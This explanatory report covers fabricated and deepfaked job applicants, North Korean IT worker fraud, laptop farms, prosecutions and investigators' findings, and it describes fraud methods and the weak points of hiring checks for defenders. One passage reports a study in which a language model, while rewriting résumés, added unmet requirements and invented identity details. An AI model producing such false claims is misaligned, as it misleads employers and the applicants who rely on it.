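# AI-fabricated professional identities in hiring, freelancing and academic platforms

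## What a fabricated professional identity is and what hiring checks

A fabricated professional identity is a false account of who a worker is and what they have done, used to get work, access or standing. In one recent case, an invented applicant named Jackie Morris won a £30,000 marketing job against 261 other candidates. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security software company ESET, created her résumé, passport, LinkedIn profile and an Instagram account with photographs of her on a beach with her husband and dog. In the video interview, software changed Moore's face and voice into hers as he talked. The voice tool cost $50 and the face-swapping tool was free, according to *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*, a report in the human-resources trade publication HRD. Moore declined the job and described the experiment at a London security conference in June 2026.

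Nearly every detail of the story comes from Moore, whose employer sells security products. *Beating 261 competitors* (Sievers, 2026) adds that Jackie applied for a number of roles, so one offer doesn't establish a success rate. Moore had earlier won a sales job as "Jack Morris", roughly himself with a different face, but the head of that firm had agreed to the experiment beforehand. The reports also disagree on how long it took to create Jack. HRD says a matter of hours, while Sievers says four months. Still, if Moore's account is right, one firm put Jackie, who doesn't exist, through its whole hiring process and offered her the job.

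People faked credentials long before generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, speech or video on request. Now one person with ordinary equipment can make nearly every part of a persona. A persona is a fabricated professional identity that someone operates, including its name, accounts, documents and history, and one person may operate many of them.

### Stolen, borrowed and synthetic identities

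A stolen identity is a real person's details used without their knowledge. In June 2025, someone applied to Nisos, an American investigations company, posing as an AI architect in Florida with more than ten years' experience. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* reports that the architect was a real person who had nothing to do with the application.

A borrowed identity belongs to a real person who consents to its use, often for pay. The standard early description is *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), from the U.S. Departments of State and the Treasury and the FBI. It concerns North Korean IT workers, who take remote technical jobs under false identities and pass their pay to the North Korean state. Some of them pay a foreigner to open a freelance account in the foreigner's own name and hand over control of it, then connect remotely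 to that person's computer to do the work. Anyone who lends an identity, address, bank account or face in this way is called a facilitator.

A synthetic identity describes a person who does not exist, like Jackie Morris, though its maker may build it partly from real people's data. In practice the categories overlap, since the forged documents described in the 2022 guidance often combine the worker's own photograph with a real person's name and number.

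Each type fails a different check. A stolen identity has a real person's clean record, but the fraud is exposed if an employer finds that person. A borrowed identity can survive even this, since its owner can appear and vouch for it. A synthetic identity may match its own documents perfectly, but it has no history beyond what its maker planted.

Fabrication also comes in degrees. In the mildest cases, a real applicant with a real history asks a large language model, an AI system that writes and answers in ordinary language, to polish a letter, but even this can introduce falsehoods. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had a model rewrite ten made-up résumés to suit various job adverts. Of 60 rewrites, 58 contained at least one claim that the original did not support, and the average was 6.8. Some of these changes were small, such as dropping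 "basic" before a skill, but others were serious. Each advert included a requirement that Takano knew the candidate did not meet, and the model added it to the résumé anyway in 47% of the measurable cases. In six rewrites, it invented identity details that the original résumé had deliberately left out.

A newer model still added unsupported claims to 18 of 20 résumés, though it invented no identities and took the planted bait only about a tenth of the time. The study is small and has a single author, and a second AI model did most of the judging. It measures what an unsupervised tool produces rather than what applicants send. Still, it means that someone can submit a partly false record without deciding to lie, and that AI-sounding prose is poor evidence of where an applicant falls on the scale.

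Applicants who invent experience on purpose are further up the scale, as are real applicants who send somebody else to the interview. Fortune (2025) reported that Ben Walker of Glider, which sells interview software that scans for AI use, attributed part of the rise in deepfake candidates to job seekers who hire professional interviewees. A deepfake is an image, voice or video that AI has generated or altered to show a person who is not there. Borrowed and stolen identities come next, and entirely invented people are at the top.

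### The parts of an identity and what they cost to fake

The 2022 guidance is a useful baseline because it appeared six months before ChatGPT. By then North Korean workers were already writing detailed, realistic histories of schools and jobs. Their résumés and covering letters took labour and fluent English to write. They reused templates across accounts, and the three agencies listed the repetition as a warning sign. A language model removes most of that work, since it can write a fresh letter for every advert. Okta (2025), a company that sells login and identity software, reported that the workers use generative AI to fill in applications, prepare for interviews and keep the job afterwards. The U.S. Department of State and FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with ten other countries, still lists unnatural, machine-translated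 phrasing as a warning sign, but with the caveat that language models can now produce convincing text. Employers used to read a tailored letter as a sign of ability because weak candidates found it harder to produce, and it becomes a weaker sign as such letters get easier to write.

Workers had to invent more for their online profiles. They named small or mid-sized Western companies as past employers, sometimes with the names of real staff and email addresses that resembled the company's own. Their portfolio websites were plain, and the agencies told employers to be wary of "surprisingly simple" ones. That advice is probably less useful now, because a model that writes code can make an elaborate site about as easily as a plain one. Code repositories, the public collections of work that programmers keep on sites such as GitHub, are probably easier to fake too, because a model can generate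 code that a faker once had to write or copy.

AI is less help in giving an identity a long online history. Nisos noticed that its applicant, supposedly a decade into a career, had a brand-new email address that appeared in no data breach, which is too little history for a career that long. But an older address may lead back to earlier personas. *How we identified a North Korean hacker*, by the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, describes how breach data connected a suspected North Korean applicant's email to a network of other aliases.

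AI seems to change checks of references and past employers the least. The workers gave false contact details for schools and former employers, so anyone who checked would reach a contact the applicant had chosen. A language model can write the reference letter, but applicants could already have an accomplice vouch for them by phone at little cost.

Faking a face and voice used to be the hard part, and in 2022 the workers mostly avoided it by preferring text chat to video calls. In a 2025 test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a researcher with no experience of image manipulation made a synthetic identity for interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. Moore spent four months on Jackie, probably because he had to hold conversations with a changed voice, build and hair, while Unit 42 only had to produce a demonstration. He kept his hands out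 of the frame because the software handled them badly, and had a clip of a frozen call ready in case it failed. Another program picked up the interviewer's questions and displayed answers for him to give.

Identity documents have become much easier and cheaper to forge. Forging one by hand can take years to master, 404 Media, a technology news site, noted in 2024. When it tested a website called OnlyFake, it received a photograph of a fake driving licence within minutes, including the carpet the licence appeared to lie on. The price was $15, according to Biometric Update's *A big-box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some*. 404 Media used another OnlyFake image to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. OnlyFake's operator pleaded guilty in February 2026. The site produced at least 10,000 documents and offered them in packs of up to 1,000, according to prosecutors in the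 U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*. How much of this was AI is less clear. Journalists called OnlyFake an AI site, while the prosecutors described a generator with a menu of options and did not mention AI.

### What each stage of remote hiring tests

An employer who never meets an applicant has to establish that the record is consistent and that the applicant is the person it describes. Most stages of remote hiring check only the record, and official advice has also tended to focus on it. In 2022 OFAC, the sanctions office of the US Treasury, told employers to check that names, locations and job histories agree across an applicant's profiles. This catches careless fakers, such as the Nisos applicant, who had conflicting résumés on different sites, but it misses those who make their profiles agree. For continuity, Moore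 even presented Jackie and Jack as married on social media.

An application usually goes first to an applicant tracking system, software that collects, sorts and often ranks applications. The software uses only the text the applicant supplies. A résumé that repeats the advert's wording tends to do well, whoever sent it, and the Nisos applicant had copied phrases from the advert word for word. Some firms then add an automated interview. Jackie Morris, a deepfake, passed one conducted by a company's chatbot.

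A recruiter then reads the résumé and holds a first call. At Kraken, the applicant joined that call under a different name from the one on the résumé, quickly changed it, and occasionally switched between voices, as if someone were coaching them. These were good reasons for suspicion, but other firms in the industry had also given Kraken a list of email addresses linked to North Korean hackers, and the applicant's address was on it. It is hard to know how far the recruiter's doubts would have gone without that list.

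A video interview tests whether someone can answer the questions, but interviewers seldom have a reason to ask whether that person is the one in the record. Lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight describe a workaround in which an accomplice appears on camera, claims technical trouble, and moves the real discussion to a phone or chat, where the worker can take over. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weak points of remote hiring. Interviewers can ask better questions. Kraken's staff asked their applicant to recommend restaurants in the city where the applicant claimed to live, and got no convincing answer. Nisos asked how "Hurricane George" had affected the applicant's Florida home and heard about "minor rain and wind", but the answer is a little hard to judge because Nisos calls the storm both a real one from 1998 and a fabrication. However,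 both companies were already suspicious when they asked.

Reference and background checks cover the history attached to a name. When an identity is stolen, that history is real and usually clean, so a check can be done correctly and still clear the wrong person. Sievers quotes a company that checked the résumé, held interviews, ran a background check and verified references before hiring a man who began uploading malware as soon as his laptop arrived. Calling a former employer on a number from an independent source, as Welling and colleagues advise, at least avoids relying on false contact details.

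The document check is tied more closely to the person, but it often tests only whether a document looks genuine. US employers must complete Form I-9 to confirm that a new worker may legally work, and Welling and colleagues warn them to accept documents that appear valid. Demanding extra papers from people who seem foreign can break anti-discrimination law. Stricter identity verification matches a live face to an official document, but a forged document with the worker's own photograph will also match.

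The last check comes after the hire, when the employer ships a laptop. The delivery needs a physical address, which gives the employer one of its better chances to verify the person's identity. Nisos's applicant asked for delivery to an address that was neither the one on the résumé nor connected with the real Floridian. Fraudulent workers usually get around this check with a laptop farm, where a facilitator keeps employers' machines running for workers abroad. The FBI (2025) warned that people in the United States, some of them unwitting, provide such addresses. Welling and colleagues suggest handing over the laptop only in person or to someone who shows photo identification.

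Moore's remedy is to meet the candidate in person at some point, which would have stopped Jackie Morris. It is weaker against a borrowed identity, since the 2026 alert reports that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins for interviews and even for contact in person. An employer who meets a candidate can confirm that the person exists, but not that the same person will do the work.

### Freelance sites and academic platforms

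Clients on freelance sites often skip most of this sequence and rely on the worker's ratings and on whatever checks the site ran when the account opened. Ratings are meant to record past work, but workers can fake them. The 2022 guidance describes workers who open a false client account, hire themselves and leave a good review, sometimes paying and receiving the money through the same PayPal account. A worker can also rent an account whose ratings someone else honestly earned. The sites can see evidence that an ordinary employer can't, such as several accounts registered with one identity document or a single account that stays logged in for days. The 2026 alert recommends that they look for such patterns.

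Academic platforms generally ask for less proof of identity. A journal editor or conference organiser may know a prospective reviewer only by an email address and a publication list. The publications may be real but belong to someone else, in which case control of the email account is the only evidence that the reviewer is who they claim to be. Because reviewing is mostly unpaid, there is usually no payroll setup, tax form or laptop delivery to prompt a closer check.

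### Cases that nobody detects

A fabricated identity that works looks like an ordinary employee, so counts of such identities include only the ones that somebody caught. When Nisos learned which other companies its applicant's team was working for, its chief executive, Ryan LaSalle, called their security staff. "Most of the companies weren't aware of it," LaSalle said in an NBC News report excerpted in Slashdot's *How One Company Finally Exposed North Korea's Massive Remote Workers Scam*. Kraken also found work email addresses under its applicant's other names, a sign that several companies had hired those personas. Discovery can also come long after the hire. Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, reports that South Korean police disclosed their first case of a suspected North Korean IT worker at a domestic company in October 2026, and that the company had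 hired the worker the year before. There were probably earlier cases that the police had not disclosed.

The published numbers have a different weakness because many of the people who produce them sell the remedy. *How a failed job interview reveals a troubling new trend* (Morse, 2025) reports that Pindrop, a security company, judged about 100 of 827 job applications to be fake. A figure like that depends on how much fabrication the company counts as fake and how many genuine people it wrongly flags. Morse also cites a survey by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing service, in which 17% of hiring managers reported meeting deepfakes. That is a share of managers, not of applicants, and it covers only what they noticed or thought they noticed. Welling and colleagues repeat an estimate from unnamed threat-intelligence groups that the number of companies infiltrated by North Korean workers rose 220%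 in twelve months. The rise may reflect both more infiltration and more searching for it, and the percentage alone cannot separate the two.

Missed cases make these counts too low, while false positives and loose definitions make them too high. Nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger. Lists of warning signs are also biased, because investigators compile them from applicants who made mistakes, such as using the wrong name on a call or giving an address that did not fit. The lists include nothing learned from fakers who avoid such mistakes.

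## Court cases and government findings on North Korean IT workers

Court cases give firmer numbers than surveys or lists of warning signs. When someone admits to helping North Korean IT workers, prosecutors can usually state how many companies hired the workers, how much those companies paid and whose names the workers used. Like other counts, these miss undetected schemes, and prosecutors have little reason to record failed applications.

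### How the scheme works

UN sanctions block most legal ways for North Korea to earn foreign currency. One Security Council resolution required member states, by December 2019, to send home all North Koreans earning income on their territory. Remote work offers a way around this, because a programmer who uses an American's name can earn an American salary without entering the United States. The US government says the money helps pay for nuclear weapons and missiles.

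The fullest official account is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team consists of 11 governments that monitor the sanctions now that the UN's panel of experts has disbanded. It estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 North Korean IT workers were living abroad in early 2025. Most were in China, with 150 to 300 in Russia and a few dozen in Laos and several African countries. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea itself. In 2023 the UN panel had put the number abroad at 3,000 to 10,000, so all of these figures are rough.

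The workers operate in teams, each with a manager who must ensure that every member brings in at least $10,000 a month and has the identity documents and payment accounts to do it. Some workers buy accounts that a freelance site has already verified. Others buy forged papers, and the Monitoring Team describes a forger in Pakistan who supplied passports, utility bills and university diplomas. At one North Korean company in China, workers pasted their own portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards they had found online, then looked up the cards' real owners on LinkedIn and copied their career histories. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to selling stolen American identities to overseas workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North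 Korean Government Revenue*.

A facilitator in the United States helps the North Korean worker use the identity there. In July 2025, the FBI listed the services facilitators provide. They open accounts on job sites, set up bank accounts and front companies, and attend online interviews in the worker's place. They also help workers buy background-check programs and access to AI models. After the hire, the employer sends a laptop to the facilitator's home. The facilitator installs remote-access software on it or connects it to a KVM switch, which lets someone elsewhere use the laptop's keyboard, screen and mouse. The employer then sees a connection from an American address.

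Wages go to an account the facilitator controls or a payment service such as Payoneer, and then to brokers who move the money abroad. Much of it becomes cryptocurrency on the way, partly because Western payment platforms have shut down workers' accounts and delayed their pay. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* describes a Vietnamese company director who converted about $2.5 million, including IT workers' earnings, for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The North Korean government reportedly takes most of each worker's wages.

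Fired workers used to offer references for their other personas, hoping the same company would hire one of them. Since late October 2024, more of them have turned to extortion, according to research that the Google-owned security company Mandiant supplied to the Monitoring Team. They threaten to publish the employer's data or give it to a competitor. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning that some have also paid facilitators to show up at companies to intimidate them.

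### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran one of the largest laptop farms that the Justice Department has prosecuted. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), North Korean workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 US companies and two foreign ones. The employers included a top-five television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker. The workers deliberately targeted some of these employers, and kept a collection of job postings from companies they wanted to join.

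Chapman received the employers' laptops at home and labelled each with the company and identity associated with it. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She received the wages by direct deposit or as payroll cheques, which she forged in the names of the stolen identities. Much of the income was recorded in the tax records of real people who had not earned it.

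Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. That July, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 that was due to go to the North Koreans and to pay another $176,850. The $176,850 is what she had charged them for her help, according to Fortune (2025), and is about 1% of the $17 million the scheme brought in.

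The $17 million averages about $55,000 for each of the 311 employers, well under a year's salary for most American programmers. Many of the jobs probably lasted only months, though the statement doesn't include how they ended. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, but these attempts were "generally unsuccessful", one of the few failures that prosecutors have described. Prosecutors don't say how many private companies turned the same workers down, so we can't calculate a success rate even for this unusually detailed case.

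### Prosecutions since June 2025

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. Eight of the searches dated from October 2024, according to the department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*. The department also brought two sets of charges. In Georgia, prosecutors accused four North Koreans, all at large, of stealing over $900,000 in cryptocurrency from companies that had hired two of them under false names. One of the two allegedly recommended a third member of the group to his employer, which hired that man too.

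The other case, in Massachusetts, concerned a network whose US manager, Kejia Wang, supervised at least five other facilitators. They kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes. Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He and another facilitator, Zhenxing Wang, set up shell companies with no staff so that the workers would appear to belong to real American businesses. One of the overseas conspirators accessed files at a Californian defence contractor and took technical data controlled under US export law. Both Wangs pleaded guilty and were sentenced in April 2026, according to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Eight other defendants were still at large.

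Smaller operators have also been prosecuted. Three men in the Georgia area, one of them a serving soldier, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to lending their identities to workers overseas. Two of them, Alexander Travis and Jason Salazar, also took drug tests in the workers' place. Erick Prince used a staffing company to supply "certified" workers whose identities he knew were false, and Matthew Knoot received laptops in Nashville addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American. Prince and Knoot were sentenced in May 2026, the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

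The table gives the sums from the official statements.

| Facilitators | US employers | Revenue from the scheme | Facilitators' payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | over 100 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay | not stated | about $1.28 million | about $59,000 | guilty pleas |
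| Erick Prince | over 64 | over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

Facilitators took a share of about 1% in Chapman's case and about 14% in the Wangs'. Phagnasay earned only $3,450. Employers have to check every system the worker could reach, which can cost more than the wages they paid. Knoot's victims spent more than $500,000 on these checks, about twice what they had paid the workers.

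The searches continued in September 2026, when agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. In October the department announced the arrests of Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo, two Americans accused of hosting laptops and helping workers get and use false documents between 2019 and 2026. Prosecutors allege that the workers earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Greig asked the department whether the arrests were connected to the Texas searches but got no answer.

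### How much the scheme earns

In March 2026 the Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies in networks that extended to Vietnam, Laos and Spain. It said North Korean IT worker schemes had generated "nearly $800 million in 2024" but did not explain how it arrived at that figure. Less than five months earlier, the Monitoring Team had estimated the workers' 2024 earnings at around $350–800 million, a little less than in 2023, citing only information from a participating government. The Treasury's figure looks like the top of that range, although the Treasury may have had other evidence. Holland & Knight (2026) has since written of $800 million "annually", but the figure is a high estimate for 2024 alone.

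The Monitoring Team's other figures allow a rough check of its revenue range. Its country estimates add up to between 1,600 and 3,100 workers, including those in North Korea. It also cites average earnings of $10,000 a month for workers abroad, and thinks those at home may earn about the same. At that rate, the workers would earn roughly $200–370 million a year in total, so even the highest headcount gives a total barely within the range. To earn $800 million, 3,100 workers would have to average nearly $260,000 each a year.

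Several things could explain the gap. The team calls its headcount conservative, and the count is for early 2025, not 2024. The best workers can earn up to $100,000 a month, and the total might also include money other than wages. But 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), an analysis from a research group that specialises in North Korea, takes the team's typical range to be $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which would widen the gap. The $800 million is best treated as an upper estimate that outsiders can't check.

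Court cases don't help narrow the range. The schemes in the table earned about $24 million over several years, or 3% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. Most of the activity may have escaped prosecution, the Treasury's estimate may be too high, or both.

### Europe, Asia and the alert of July 2026

All these prosecutions are American, so evidence about other regions comes mainly from security companies and government intelligence. Mandiant saw the workers expand in Europe during 2024, especially in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom. In late 2024 one worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them to vouch for others. The workers claimed to come from countries including Italy, Japan and Ukraine.

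The workers have deceived employers in Asia, even in China, where most of them live. One group got jobs with a regional hospital network there in late 2023, according to the Monitoring Team. Another group did animation work for Japanese studios, Amazon and HBO Max while posing as people of other nationalities. Analysts at 38 North discovered this from files exposed on a misconfigured North Korean cloud server. South Korean police disclosed their first case at a domestic company in October 2026. That month Australia sanctioned several North Koreans and companies over the scheme.

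The governments behind the Monitoring Team issued the joint alert of 31 July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The firm also notes that companies may be liable under sanctions law even if they employ a North Korean worker unwittingly.

The alert has little detail on AI. The U.S. Department of State, the FBI and their partners write that the workers use increasingly sophisticated methods, "including the integration of AI", to hide their identities and expand their activities. AI otherwise appears only in the list of warning signs, and the alert includes no cases or counts of its use. The governments are more specific about the use of real people. Proxies in other countries send the workers images of identity documents for registering accounts,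 then leave the work to them. Besides the stand-ins at interviews and meetings mentioned earlier, the alert describes people who let the workers use their bank accounts for a cut of the wages.

In an October 2026 notice, the FBI reported that North Korean workers now hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible and to sit the interviews, according to Greig. They also increasingly subcontract the job itself for a fraction of the salary. An American company could therefore unknowingly employ a freelancer in Pakistan who was hired by a North Korean and works under an American's name. The North Koreans also look for people in the United States who are in financial difficulty and pay them to appear on camera, take urine tests or submit fingerprints. In 2025 the FBI had recommended drug tests and in-person fingerprinting to confirm a worker's identity,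 and these payments make both checks less reliable.

### How much AI the court record contains

The official statements on these cases hardly mention AI. The statement on Chapman's sentence doesn't mention it at all. The announcements of the Wangs' indictment and sentences mention it only in describing the equipment made by a defence contractor whose files the conspirators took. The statements on Didenko, Prince, Knoot and the three identity lenders attribute nothing to AI. Prosecutors describe real people's names, rooms full of laptops and Americans who were willing to help.

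The lack of references to AI in these court cases is weak evidence that the workers did not use it. To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the defendants deceived employers, and it makes little difference whether a person or a language model wrote the résumé. The cases also lag behind the conduct they cover. Knoot was sentenced almost three years after his laptop farm closed in August 2023, so the court record provides little evidence about the tools that workers have now.

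Investigators outside the courts describe much more use of AI. The Monitoring Team, citing a single unnamed company, reports that workers use websites that generate faces of people who don't exist, so they don't have to post traceable photographs. Mandiant found that suspected workers who applied for jobs in the spring of 2024 used AI writing tools. Microsoft has described workers using an application called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, according to The Hacker News (2026). This makes a stolen identity easier to use, but the worker still needs one. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned a North Korean company that it accused of helping workers use AI to try to get hired at US companies.

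The dates of two cases suggest that the scheme doesn't need AI, since workers got hired before chatbots were widely available. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay lent out their identities from September 2019 to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The North Koreans charged with stealing cryptocurrency had allegedly got their jobs in December 2020 and May 2021. AI has probably since made applications quicker to write and faces easier to fake, but someone still has to receive the employer's laptop, and the workers still pay people to apply for jobs by hand. The court cases don't show how much AI has improved the workers' chances, because they don't include how many applications the workers sent before and after they started using it.

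## Operators' files, tracked personas and AI companies' logs

The workers' files include some of the failed applications that court records leave out, because teams with earnings targets track their applications and the responses. Investigators have found such files on code-hosting sites, and one company obtained similar records by playing along with a fraudulent applicant. AI companies have also examined what suspected workers typed into their models.

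### Files on GitLab

In February 2026 GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, published findings from private projects that belonged to North Korean operators. Many of the findings concern fake recruiters who send malware to job-hunting developers, but some of the projects held the records of IT workers looking for paid work.

The largest collection of personas came from a small team of developers who started in 2021 and were busiest from late 2024 to mid-2025. They automated most of the work of making synthetic identities. They gathered photographs from social media and AI image generators, swapped faces between them to get new headshots, and put the headshots on fake passports with invented details. They then opened email and professional networking accounts in those names and programmed the accounts to make connections and message potential clients. A control panel recorded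 which accounts and messages got results.

GitLab could count the personas because the team accidentally uploaded a copy of its database in September 2024 and had also stored code on GitLab that contained the key to the encrypted parts. The database listed 135 identities and more than 73,000 leads. The identities were supposedly from 11 countries, most often Serbia. Just over 40% of the team's attempts to get an identity officially verified had succeeded. The final number of personas may be much higher, because the team worked on the system far more intensively in the following months.

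The same team reached at least 48 private codebases, the number on which it used a tool it had written. The tool copied a client's code to the team's own storage and sent changes back under the right persona's name, which kept team members from signing one persona's work with another's name. One client may have several codebases, and one persona may work on many, so dividing 48 by 135 doesn't give a success rate.

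Another operator, working alone and mostly by hand, ran at least 21 personas between May 2021 and February 2025. The personas used the stolen or shared identities of real people from the United States, Canada, Ukraine, Estonia and Macedonia. Each had a folder with identity documents, résumés, signatures and payment card details. For five of the eight American identities, the operator used ordinary photo-editing software to put their own face on a stolen document and left the valid details unchanged. The files also held personal information on almost 8,000 employees of a large American hospitality company. GitLab couldn't find this data in any known leak and suspects that the operator stole it or bought it privately.

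A third operator, in Moscow, preferred a few detailed personas. In April 2025 this worker took photographs of themselves, used AI services to turn them into professional portraits, and then uploaded the originals with the location data still attached. By mid-2025 the worker had a job at a small American technology agency, which contracted them out to five other organisations. The files suggest that the worker may have written to outsiders as one of the agency's executives. GitLab could not tell whether the executive was complicit.

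The Moscow worker and a colleague also discussed how to recruit people in the United States and Britain to host laptops for a fixed fee plus the electricity and internet bills. They would accept hosts who refused to lend their identities or attend meetings. GitLab infers that the workers found location checks harder to beat than identity checks. A single conversation from March 2025 is weak evidence for that, and the FBI has since described North Koreans paying Americans to appear on camera and submit fingerprints.

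### Earnings of a cell in Beijing

GitLab also found the accounts of a cell that probably lives and works together in Beijing. Personnel files list the manager's seven workers as researchers at a Kim Il Sung University centre in the city, which may be their official reason for being in China. They build websites and mobile apps for freelance clients. For each project they keep samples of the persona's writing, along with notes on the facilitator's circumstances and temperament, so that one worker can take over from another. A client who has written to one freelancer for months may therefore have been dealing with several people.

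The manager tracked each worker's income every quarter. From the start of 2022 to September 2025, the cell reported $1.64 million, 13% less than its target of $1.88 million. GitLab puts the average at about $117,000 a quarter, or $14,000 per worker, excluding the manager. That figure divides the total by 14 quarters, but the period has 15, which lowers the average to about $109,000. Each worker brought in roughly $52,000 to $56,000 a year, depending on which average is used.

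That is less than half of the $10,000 a month that managers must get from each worker, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Fortune (2025) attributes the same quota to a defector. The Beijing cell's targets come to only about $5,000 a month per worker, so the quota can't apply to everyone. It may be meant for workers with salaried jobs.

The cell's earnings give another way to check the US Treasury's claim that the scheme generated nearly $800 million in 2024. If every worker earned what the Beijing workers did, that total would take 14,000 to 15,000 workers. The Monitoring Team's estimates add up to 3,100 at most. Even $350 million, the bottom of its revenue range, would take more than 6,000.

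This calculation is very rough. It relies on one cell of freelancers, and a worker who holds two or three American salaries at once could earn several times as much. Workers may also hide income from their manager, who may hide some from Pyongyang. But if the Beijing cell is anywhere near typical, either there are many more workers than the Monitoring Team thinks or they earn much less than the Treasury says.

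### Reused accounts and portfolios

After GitLab published its findings, the security company Group-IB looked up one of the published email addresses and found a GitHub account that was still active in March 2026. In October 2023 its operators presented the owner as Nicolas Sammaritano, a web developer in Buenos Aires. By May 2024 they presented the owner as Caddo Smith of Texas, with much the same skills. Another profile in the same network used the name Mirko Djuricic in some of its materials and Aaron Groenke in others. The operators kept a shared set of projects, résumés and web pages, and changed the biography when they needed a new persona.

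Nisos' *DPRK IT Worker Tradecraft Between 2022 and 2025* describes the same habit, with one GitHub account serving as the work history of two personas, one with ten years' experience and the other with six. From 2023 the workers built portfolio sites from a ready-made template, which explains why so many look alike. For their profile pictures, they used cartoons in 2022, pasted their own faces onto the bodies in stock photographs in 2023, and have used AI to blend the two since 2024. One blended picture appears to draw on a photograph of the South Korean actor Lee Dong-wook.

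Reused material helps a recruiter who thinks to search for it, but it is hard to say how common reuse is, because investigators find new personas by following email addresses, projects and pictures shared with known personas. This kind of search would miss a persona that shares nothing with any other.

Group-IB also found an archive with the working files of two personas. The folder for Dominic Williams contained a generated Californian driving licence. The files for Dejan Teofilovic were far more complete and included logins for email, payment services, freelance sites and OpenAI. A note indicates that the Teofilovic account on the freelance site Upwork came from a broker, though Group-IB could not confirm the sale.

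The archive included a library of replies to job adverts, sorted by skill and by platform. In some, the applicant claimed to be such an exact match that the client needn't consider anyone else. In others, the applicant offered to reuse existing code and finish sooner, perhaps because closer questioning would have shown that they lacked the skills they claimed. The workers had also saved prompts asking ChatGPT for more natural English. But the oldest sample replies seem to date from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so the workers were adding AI to a system of templates they already had.

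### How many applications lead to interviews and jobs

None of these files show how often applicants got through each stage of hiring. The best figures on that come from Okta and Nisos, which both sell services that help employers avoid such hires.

*North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) links more than 130 identities tracked by Okta to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. (A later Okta post says 500 companies, which looks like a slip.) About half of the companies were outside the technology industry, and 27% were outside the United States. At most 10% of the candidates went on to a further interview.

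Each of those first interviews, about 50 per identity, means a false application got past whatever software and recruiters the company used to sort applicants. According to Okta, its head of threat research, Brett Winterford, credits generative AI with "remarkably effective" CVs and cover letters. They may well be effective, but Conant and Tilley don't report how many applications the workers sent, so we can't use their data to calculate a success rate for the written stage or tell whether AI raised it.

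At least nine in ten of the workers who got a first interview appear not to have got a second. Most genuine candidates don't get a second interview either, and some of these workers were probably rejected because they were weaker than other applicants or had trouble with English. Okta doesn't compare them with honest applicants who had similar résumés, so its data can't show how often interviewers detected the fakes. Okta did see signs that some of the workers had started jobs at companies in several industries, but it doesn't say how many.

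Okta won't say how it collected the data, because it doesn't want the workers to find out. Conant and Tilley say they have "less confidence" in the figure for further interviews than in the rest. Companies may arrange later interviews differently from first ones, and if that makes them harder for Okta to see, the true share could be above 10%. The 130 identities may also be unusually active or careless, since such identities are easier to track. Okta acknowledges that North Korean workers look a lot like other people who secretly hold several remote jobs. It separates them using technical evidence, behaviour and reports from employers. It says that police and other companies support its conclusions, but outsiders can't check how many identities it misclassified.

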